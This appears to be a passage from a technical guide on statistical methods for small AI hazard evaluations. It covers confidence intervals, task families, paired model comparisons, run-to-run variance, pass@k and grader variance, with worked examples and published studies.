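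The interval estimates how much the score could change if the same specialists had thought of 40 different tasks while following the same instructions and discarding drafts for the same reasons. It doesn't cover differences between the tasks such specialists tend to write and the problems a real attacker would face. Even when the interval is wide, a claim about real attacks should therefore usually be more uncertain.

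Hand-picking tasks can shift a score in a way the interval doesn't reflect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured such a shift on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Choosing a few repositories with equal probability, regardless of size, and then choosing tasks within them lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with the full set. Careful selection can also make scores vary less than random sampling does. In the same paper, scores from 40 tasks spread evenly over eight repositories varied slightly less than scores from 40 tasks chosen at random. Specialists who make sure to choose tasks from every part of a field may get the same benefit, in which case the standard interval is a little too wide.

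A developer can make its interval easier to interpret by publishing who wrote the tasks, what the tasks had to cover and why the writers discarded drafts. It can do this in general terms without revealing any task.

### The normal approximation

The standard interval starts from the share of tasks passed, *p*, and the number of tasks, *n*:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

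For 20 passes out of 40, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 34.5% to 65.5%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve more closely as their number grows. About 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval extends that far on either side of the score.

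Miller recommended this interval in 2024, when most published test results had no error bars. It works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions but has several faults when there are only a few dozen tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes these faults in detail.

The most obvious fault appears when a model passes every task or none. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that 40 tasks are enough to establish a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Near those extremes, the interval can include impossible values. For 38 passes out of 40, it runs from 88.2% to 101.8%. In a 40-task test, this happens whenever the model passes or fails only one, two or three tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

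The interval is also too narrow even for middling scores, though this is harder to notice. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 50%. On a 40-task test, the interval contains 50% only if the model passes between 15 and 25 tasks, which happens 91.9% of the time. With 14 passes, the interval stops at 49.8%. The stated error rate is 5%, but the actual rate here is about 8%.

#### The coverage study

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the interval misses the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. Because they had set the true rates, they could calculate coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate.

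In simulated tests of 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller tests. A 40-task hazard test is between the simulated sizes of 30 and 100, so its coverage would probably be more than 2.5 percentage points below 95% on average.

The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, including those near 0% and 100%, where the normal approximation is least accurate. A developer can't use it to work out the error rate of an interval around a score near the middle of the scale. The average is still relevant to hazard testing, because a developer that runs the same test on successive models may see scores rise from near 0% to near 100%.

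### Three better intervals

**Wilson.** The normal approximation calculates the standard error from the observed score, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval instead tries every possible true rate and keeps those that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where each standard error comes from the rate under trial. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with *z* = 1.96, gives:

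centre = (*p* + *z*² / 2*n*) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*² / *n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)

For 20 out of 40, the interval is 35.2% to 64.8%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) explains the centre of the interval as the score the tester would get after adding about four imaginary results, half passes and half failures. This pulls extreme scores towards 50% and stops the interval from shrinking to zero width.

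The **Clopper–Pearson** (exact) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of passing 20 or more tasks, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of passing 20 or fewer. In the example, the interval is 33.8% to 66.2%. If the tasks are independent, its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

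The **Beta-Bernoulli** interval is a Bayesian interval that starts from a prior belief about the true pass rate and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the updated belief after *S* passes in *n* tasks is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *n* − *S*. For 20 passes in 40 tasks, both parameters are 21, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 35.1% to 64.9%. A tester who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in this range. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

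| Method | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 34.5% to 65.5% | 88.2% to 101.8% |
| Wilson | 35.2% to 64.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 33.8% to 66.2% | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 35.1% to 64.9% | 83.5% to 98.5% |

When the model passes 20 of 40 tasks, the choice of method hardly matters, and every interval includes the alarm line at 60%. At 38 of 40, the normal approximation puts the lower limit almost five percentage points higher than the other methods do. At 0 of 40, the better methods all give an upper limit of about 9%, while the normal approximation gives zero.

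Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval was expected to do well in their main simulation because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. They also tested other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the normal approximation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) independently recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, based on simulated tests of 15 to 100 items with true pass rates from 2% to 98% and on small samples from real benchmark results. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers.

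Wilson is therefore a sensible default. Its coverage can dip below 95% at some true rates, so a developer that wants guaranteed coverage might prefer Clopper–Pearson, though its interval is two or three points wider. Either is better than the simple bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws 40 results from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and records how much the score varies. Bowyer and colleagues found its coverage too low in small tests, and Arawjo strongly advises against using it with fewer than 100 items. If a model fails all 40 tasks, every resampled set also contains 40 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as it does with the normal approximation.

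All these methods assume the marks are correct. The two experts disagreed on eight answers, and the score could be anywhere from 18 to 26 depending on how those are marked. The interval does not include this uncertainty.

### Tasks that come in families

The calculations so far also assume that the 40 results are independent. They probably aren't, because the tasks in the example come in 10 families of four. A model that misreads a family's shared scenario may fail all four tasks, so the fourth task in a family adds less information than the first task in a new one.

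The size of this effect depends on the correlation between results in the same family, written ρ. Suppose there are *k* families of *m* tasks, so that *n* = *km*. Each result has variance σ², any two results in the same family have correlation ρ, and results from different families are unrelated. The number of passes in one family is a sum of *m* results. Its variance consists of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

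variance of one family's total = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The families are independent, so the variance of the overall total is *k* times as large. The average score is that total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent tasks. Survey statisticians call the second the design effect and have long used it to plan surveys that interview several people in each household or village. It equals 1 when ρ is 0, so grouping tasks into families doesn't change the variance, and *m* when ρ is 1, so each family counts as a single task.

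With families of four and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The 40 tasks carry as much information as about 21 independent ones (40 / 1.9). The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, from 7.9 to 10.9 points, and the normal interval widens from about 35–65% to about 29–71%. Using 21 tasks instead of 40 in the Wilson formula gives about 30–70%.

Adding tasks to the existing scenarios would improve precision very little. Doubling the test to 80 tasks by writing four more for each scenario would raise the design effect to 3.1 and give the precision of about 26 independent tasks. Adding 10 new scenarios with four tasks each would instead give the precision of about 42.

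#### Estimating the effect from the test itself

A tester who doesn't know ρ can calculate a clustered standard error, which Miller recommended for questions that come in groups. The calculation compares each family's number of passes with the number expected from the overall score. Suppose the 10 families produced 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 passes. At an overall score of 50%, the expected number is two per family. The squared differences from two add up to 20, so the clustered standard error is √20 / 40, or about 11.2 points. This is close to the 10.9 points for a ρ of 0.3.

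The correction can be large on real tests. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by 10% on one set of reading comprehension questions, roughly tripled on another, and grew by 88% on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages.

However, ten families are too few for a reliable clustered standard error, which tends to be too small when there are few clusters. Anglin simulated texts grouped by author, which have the same structure as tasks grouped by family. Intervals were accurate only when they used both the smaller effective number of observations and adjusted degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom reflect how much information the estimate of the spread is based on, and are commonly set to the number of families minus one. With nine degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.26, and the interval widens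 from 29–71% to about 25–75%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with grouped questions. In small tests, neither the simple nor the clustered normal interval reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did so at every size. They again generated the data from the model that the analysis assumed, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. A real hazard test might have one family that behaves very differently from the rest, and with ten families, evaluators would be unlikely to notice that the model was wrong.

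### Borrowing information from earlier results

Qiu tested how well the design effect predicts the behaviour of real scores. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates but not the mix of difficulty levels, and recorded a small mathematics model's score on each set.

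| Templates | Problems per template | SD of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

Every row has 100 problems and an ordinary interval about 13.5 points wide. With only 10 templates, that interval missed the true score about half the time. Differences between templates explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in success, so more variants of the same template added little information.

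Code repositories had a much weaker effect, typically explaining only about 3% of the variation in SWE-bench Verified results. Still, taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the SD from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making the set about as precise as 26 random tasks. If tasks within each family in the invented example were as alike as those from the same mathematics template, its 40 tasks would be about as precise as 12 independent ones. If they were only as alike as tasks from the same repository, the equivalent would be about 36. Tasks that share a detailed scenario may be closer to the mathematics case, but the figure for a hazard test would have to be estimated from its own results.

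Bootstrapping whole families instead of single tasks can allow for families, but it fails when there are very few of them. In the mathematics test, resampling whole templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates and 85% with 10. In the software test, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one. If all 40 tasks come from one repository, every resampled set contains the same tasks, so the interval cannot reflect how results might differ on another repository.

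Qiu estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The mathematics estimate used results on 15 separate source questions, and the software estimate used the results of 10 other AI systems on the same tasks. For scores based on the average success rate, this raised coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%, even where resampling had failed. In the software test, results from three earlier systems predicted how much the score would vary almost as well as results from ten.

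A developer that has already given its secret test to several models can do the same without writing a single new task. There are some limits, though:

- The correlation depends on the model as well as the tasks. Among the software systems it ranged from less than 1% to about 7%. An older model that failed nearly everything gives little idea of how a model that passes half the tasks will vary between families.
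- Results from more models do not add more families. If every earlier model took the same 10 families, the estimate of ρ still depends on those 10. In the mathematics test, estimates from nine source questions typically put the predicted spread anywhere from 26% too low to 11% too high. Retired tasks from older tests of the same kind could help here.
- The widened interval was still too narrow when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With 20 templates its coverage was 85%, and with 10 it was 76%. This matters for hazard tests that report the most a model can do over repeated runs.

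The textbook formula also predicted that the SD of the mathematics scores would be 2.77 times as large with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template sets each used a large share of the available templates, so they overlapped heavily and their scores varied unusually little. When Qiu allowed for this overlap, the prediction rose to 3.49. A developer that uses much of its bank of secret tasks in every test should likewise expect scores to vary less than they would on newly written tasks.

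### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more capable than an older one they already judged acceptable. If both models took the same test, it is best to compare their results task by task. Some tasks are hard for every model, and comparing results on the same task removes that shared difficulty from the difference between the models' scores.

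Suppose an older model passed 14 of the 40 tasks, and the new model passed 20:

| | Older model passes | Older model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New model passes** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **New model fails** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The new model scored 15 points higher. A reader who knows only the two totals has to combine their standard errors as if the models had taken different tests:

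standard error of the difference = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 10.9 points

This gives an interval from about −6 to +36 points, so the new model might be slightly worse. The paired calculation uses the 10 tasks on which the models got different results. Each task has a difference of +1, 0 or −1, and the variance of these differences is 10/40 − 0.15², or about 0.23. The standard error falls to √(0.23 / 40), or about 7.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 29.8 points.

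That interval just excludes zero, so the new model appears to be better. But it again relies on the normal approximation, this time with only 10 informative tasks. A more careful method by Bonett and Price adds one imaginary task to each of the two cells in which the models differ, then repeats the calculation with 42 tasks. Its interval runs from about −1 to +30 points. The evidence still favours the new model, but the models could be equally capable.

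Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, while Arawjo prefers Bonett and Price's. They may disagree partly because they judged the methods differently. Bowyer and colleagues looked at average coverage over cases in which the two models' results were usually positively correlated. Arawjo also looked at the worst case, and included lopsided patterns in which one model did better on nearly all the tasks where the two models' results differed. Such patterns are plausible when a developer compares a new model with a much weaker predecessor, which is a reason to take Arawjo's advice for hazard tests.

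The normal approximation fails when two models get the same result on every task, because it gives a difference of exactly zero with no uncertainty. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the exact upper limit for how often they might disagree on further tasks, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For 40 independent tasks this is 8.8%, so two models with identical results could still differ on about one new task in eleven.

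Families matter in a paired comparison too. If the new model's eight extra passes all came from two scenarios, they would be much weaker evidence of a general improvement than if each came from a different scenario. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error, which applies the same calculation as before to the differences instead of the scores. The correction may be smaller than for a single score, because a scenario that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and that shared effect cancels out of the difference.

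Even with pairing, small tests detect only large improvements. Miller calculated that a test would need 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models, under favourable assumptions that include no variation between runs. The same formula, with one run per task and Miller's illustrative figures for the variation between runs, implies that 40 independent tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. So a developer that finds no significant difference between its new model and the previous one on such a test has not shown that the two are equally capable.

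## Repeating runs and dividing effort between tasks, runs and graders

The model in the invented example attempted each of the 40 tasks once and passed 20. If the developer ran the same test again, the model would probably fail some of the tasks it had passed and pass some it had failed. Test-retest stability describes how much the score would change between runs. A developer with a budget for more testing has to choose between more runs, more tasks and more graders, which reduce the uncertainty by very different amounts.

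### Why a second run gives a different score

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, its answers can vary between runs. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

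Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores change from run to run. They tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gap remained at temperature 0, where one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

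Small differences grow in long agent tasks because the model's output becomes part of its later input. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, until one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They then searched different parts of the code. One run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other solved the task.

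Runs can also follow the same overall plan but differ in the details. An agent might search first every time but type a different query. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared ten runs on each of 19 tasks. On scales where 1 means identical, consistency was 0.87 for the order in which agents used their tools and 0.69 for the details of what they asked the tools to do.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow or overloaded services, tool errors, and rules about when to retry or give up. They counted timed-out attempts as failures, so a slow server could lower a model's score. A provider may also update a model without announcing it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives this as one reason to repeat a test even at temperature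 0.

### Measuring stability task by task

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) repeated a small test of coding agents five times. The test has 16 scenarios, each run with two simulated users, one relaxed and one mildly rude, for a total of 32 scenario points. They chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, because it could complete many scenarios but not reliably. They used automated checks to determine whether each attempt passed.

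| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenario points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

On 16 of the 32 scenario points, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. The benchmark's headline score, which averages the pass rate with five ratings from a language model, still varied little over the five runs, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and an SD of 0.94. Arawjo warns that averaging over runs hides disagreement on individual tasks.

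The counts in the table are enough to separate chance between runs from real differences between tasks. If a model's true pass rate on a task is *q*, the result of one run has variance *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero for a task the model always passes or always fails and highest when it passes half the time. With five runs, the estimate for one task is:

run variance for a task = *p*(1 − *p*) × 5/4

Here *p* is the share of runs the model passed, and the factor of 5/4 corrects for estimating the pass rate from the same five runs. The average over the 32 points is about 0.128. The variance of the 32 observed pass rates is 0.100, but some of that is chance, because each rate comes from only five runs. Subtracting 0.128 / 5 leaves about 0.074 for real differences between tasks.

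The pass rate from a single run of all 32 points would therefore vary with an SD of √(0.128 / 32), or about 6.3 percentage points. The formula assumes each task has a fixed pass rate, like a biased coin. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) supports this assumption with data from one model, which answered each question 50 times. Batches of responses to the same question became more alike as the batches grew, and were more alike than responses to different questions.

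A simpler method is to run the whole test several times and take the SD of the totals, but this wastes information. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated 100 tasks with five runs each and estimated the run variance both ways. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate. However, the task-by-task method assumes that chance affects each task separately. A server fault or an unannounced update can affect many tasks in one run, making the totals vary more than expected from the task-by-task estimate. Calculating both estimates is useful because a large gap between them suggests that something changed between runs.

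Random variation between runs is larger on small tests. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the median SD of a single run's score was 1.5 points over 500 tasks. With the same variation per task, a 40-task test would have an SD of about 5.3 points. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that their stored memories are out of date, ran fixed 20-item subsets five times and found SDs of 1.7 to 4.7 points in overall accuracy.

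#### What repeated runs miss

Repeating a test under the same settings does not reveal errors caused by those settings. Kimi K2.6 came last on the AgentLens leaderboard with 28.1 out of 100, mainly because the service that hosted the model mishandled its instructions to tools. Twenty of the 21 reviews of its attempts reported this problem. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the developers' own servers and 60.6 through an outside provider, a gap far larger than its standard deviation of 0.94 between runs.

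A developer can check for this by changing a setting that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the hosting service. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls the check with reworded prompts parallel-forms reliability. In a hazard test, a fault that makes a capable model look weak is more dangerous than the reverse, so low scores need this check as much as high ones.

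#### Stability as a share of the variance

Mustahsan and colleagues measure stability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is more capable and more consistent.

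That conclusion is misleading for a danger threshold, because GPT-5 has the better coefficient but the less repeatable score. At a 6.6% pass rate, the total variance is only about 0.062, so a single run's score has an SD of about 4 points even though 70% of the variance is chance. At GPT-5's 44.2% pass rate, the total variance is about 0.247 and the score has an SD of about 6 points. GPT-5's results look more stable as a share of the variance because it reliably passes some questions and reliably fails others. A report on a hazard test should therefore give the run-to-run SD in points, whether or not it also gives a correlation.

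### Ten attempts on one network

The UK AI Security Institute tests cyberattack capability on a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. One model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. The completion rate doubled, but the number of attempts was small.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. If both versions were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). The Wilson intervals are also wide, at about 11–60% for the older version and 31–83% for the newer one.

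This doesn't show that the two versions were equally capable. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the Institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and slightly more with Fisher's test. Other evidence about the newer checkpoint could still show that an improvement is likely.

The test has ten runs of one task, so more runs would measure performance on this network more precisely but would not measure performance on other networks. The newer version might fail every time against different software or a defence that this range lacks, or succeed every time on a network with a shorter route in.

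One completion proves that the model can carry out this attack. Wang similarly notes that a single solution to an important unsolved problem would be convincing despite the sample size of one. But estimating how often a model could break into company networks in general requires a sample of networks. Wang also notes that an agent may do a lot of work and yield only a pass or a fail. Recording how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed would get more information from the same ten runs.

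### Average success and success at least once

The average pass rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Testers often report another figure, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed is written pass^*k*. If a model passed a task in *c* of *m* runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two as:

at least one of *k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

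all *k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one pass. The final score is the average over all tasks.

| | Average | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 on AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
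| Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

On the simulated network, the older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which gives a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The newer one succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives 100%. The twofold difference in completion rate almost disappears over five attempts because both checkpoints would usually succeed at least once.

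The most relevant figure depends on whether an attacker can recognise a failure and try again. Someone trying to break into a computer often knows at once whether an attempt worked, and can easily make another. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts describes that threat better, with *k* limited by the attacker's budget and by the risk that failed attempts alert the defender. A novice with a written laboratory plan may need to spend months on it to find out whether it is sound. Generating ten plans then helps little, so the average success rate is closer to the real risk. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed matters to someone who wants to leave the model to work unsupervised.

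A threshold is incomplete unless it states the number of attempts allowed per task, because that number can decide the verdict. Suppose that in the invented example the model's true pass rates average 50% and have a variance of 0.15 between tasks. A model that passes a task at rate *q* fails it twice in a row with probability (1 − *q*)². Averaged over all tasks, this probability is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance, or 0.5² + 0.15 = 0.40. The model would therefore pass 60% of the tasks at least once in two attempts, exactly at the alarm line.

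Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If graders wrongly pass 3% of failed answers, a model has a 14% chance of at least one pass in five attempts at a task it can never do. A tester who counts a task as solved after any pass should have a second expert check the pass on each task that the model passed only once.

### How much more tasks and more runs help

For the average score, the uncertainty divides into parts that shrink at different rates:

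score variance = task variance / *n* + run variance / (*n* × *r*) + grader variance / *g* + remainder

The test has *n* tasks, *r* runs of each task and *g* graders who mark every answer. Task variance measures how much the model's true pass rate differs between tasks. Run variance measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task, and grader variance measures how much graders differ in leniency. The remaining variance includes the effects of disagreements about particular answers and of anything that affected a whole day's testing.

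In the invented example, a result with a 50% pass rate has a total variance of 0.25. A task variance of 0.15 leaves 0.10 for runs, which is close to the 0.11 that Bjarnason and colleagues' median SD implies. With graders and the remainder left out, the standard errors are:

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one run each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 tasks, two runs each | 80 | 7.1 points |
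| 40 tasks, five runs each | 200 | 6.5 points |
| 40 tasks, endless runs | – | 6.1 points |
| 80 tasks, one run each | 80 | 5.6 points |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points |

Eighty tasks with one run each give a more precise score than 40 tasks, however many times each of the 40 is run. Adding tasks reduces the first two terms of the formula, while repeating runs reduces only the second. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument for a fixed number of attempts. When task variance is five times run variance, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten.

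Two mistakes are common with repeated runs. One is to treat 40 tasks with five runs each as 200 independent results, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 6.5. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that makes this mistake a few pages before the correct one. The other is to report only the spread between repeated runs. The difference between two single runs of the same 40 tasks would have an SD of √(2 × 0.10 / 40), or about 7 points. Averaging enough runs would remove almost all of this variation, but the score would still have a standard error of 6.1 points as an estimate of performance on other tasks. Wang criticises a well-known agent benchmark for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone.

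Extra runs help even less when tasks come in families. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, running each of the 40 tasks five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 10.9 points to 9.9. Doubling the test to 20 families of four, with one run per task, reduces it to 7.7.

#### When extra runs are worth paying for

New tasks are often much more expensive than new runs because they need so much specialist work. If creating a task costs *c*₁, and running and grading one attempt costs *c*₂, a test with *n* tasks costs *n*(*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂). Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives:

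best number of runs = √((*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (run variance / task variance))

If a task costs 50 times as much as a run, the best design in the example has about six runs per task. If experts have to read every answer, each run costs more, and when a task costs only ten times as much as a run, the best design has two or three runs per task. A developer that can't write any more tasks can only add runs, which can average out most of the random variation between runs.

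Extra runs are also more valuable when comparing two models on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel but random variation between runs does not. Wang examined many pairs of models on several benchmarks and found that run noise typically exceeded task noise in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang could detect a difference of about 8 points between typical models with pairing alone, and of 2 to 4 points by also averaging over many answers. This finding doesn't apply when comparing one model's score with a fixed threshold, because task difficulty doesn't cancel.

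### Why more tasks do not correct a lenient grader

The grader term in the formula is divided only by *g*, the number of graders, so adding tasks or runs doesn't shrink it. Suppose experts differ in leniency with an SD of 5 points, about the spread among the three experts who scored harmful content for Jin and colleagues. Using one grader then raises the standard error of the 40-task score from 7.9 to 9.4 points. With 400 tasks it would be 5.6, and no number of tasks could bring it below 5.0, because the same person's leniency affects every mark.

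Adding a second grader who marks every answer reduces the grader term from 5.0 to 3.5 points. If more experts are available, sharing the marking among them is better. With eight graders who each mark ten of the 40 answers, every answer still gets two marks, but averaging leniency over eight people reduces the grader term to about 1.8 points. This requires six more experts with permission to see the tasks, which may be harder to arrange than the marking.

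Rerunning a model grader doesn't solve the problem either. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, three complete runs gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two agents. When the same model graded the same records three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.8 points, so the grader's inconsistency was about as large as the variation between full runs. Repeating the runs or the grading wouldn't reveal a grader that is too lenient.

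### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is psychologists' name for this way of dividing up error, and Cronbach and colleagues gave the standard account in 1972. Tasks, runs and graders are called facets. A facet is random if the ones in the test stand for a larger set that the tester could have drawn on instead. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which compares human and AI graders of essays, treats both tasks and graders as random on this basis. A facet is fixed if the tester would use the same conditions every time. If a hazard test always uses the same prompt and tools, its standard error doesn't account for how the model would do with other prompts or tools.

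A generalizability study first collects results under several conditions of each facet and estimates how much variance each facet contributes. The calculation from the AgentLens counts is a small example with two facets, tasks and runs. A decision study then puts those variances into the formula to predict the error of tests with other numbers of tasks, runs and graders. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a decision study to plan audits of the brands that language models recommend, because a single reliability figure can't show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

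The theory also separates two kinds of error. Relative error includes only effects that change the order of the test takers, such as a task that is unusually hard for one model. Absolute error adds effects that move everyone's score together, such as a lenient grader or a set of easy tasks. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a coefficient for each:

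generalizability coefficient = *V*(test takers) / (*V*(test takers) + relative error variance)

dependability index Φ = *V*(test takers) / (*V*(test takers) + absolute error variance)

The first is enough for ranking models. For an alarm line, a developer needs the absolute error, given as a standard error in points. When only one model has taken the test, the developer can't tell whether a task is hard for every model or just for this one. This doesn't matter for the standard error, because absolute error includes both kinds of difficulty.

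Estimating the variances requires a lot of data. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, used 14,400 scores from 300 writers. A hazard test with two graders must estimate the variance between graders from a single difference. If leniency is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its true standard deviation would then run from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The standard calculation can also produce a negative variance, which researchers by convention set to zero. If two graders happen to give the same total, the estimated variance may be zero even though a third grader might disagree with them.

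### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The UK AI Security Institute has published a method that estimates all these sources of variation in one model and expresses the uncertainty about each. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiBayES*, along with free software. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, which can take any value and equals zero at 50%. For the invented example, a suitable model would be:

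log-odds of passing = overall level + family effect + task effect + grader effect

The family, task and grader effects each come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown spread. The analysis starts with a prior for each unknown quantity, including the spreads, and updates it with every individual mark. Repeated runs enter as several results for the same task, so they don't count as new tasks.

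The main benefit is partial pooling. If a model passes all four tasks in one family, its raw pass rate is 100%, but four results are too few to trust that figure. The hierarchical estimate moves towards the average of the other families, and it moves further when a family has few results or when the families seem alike. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The method can also handle missing data, such as when an expert marked only half of the answers.

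One of their demonstrations combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated pass rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two pass rates. That is sensible if both fields matter equally, but the developer of a hazard test has to decide explicitly what the score should mean.

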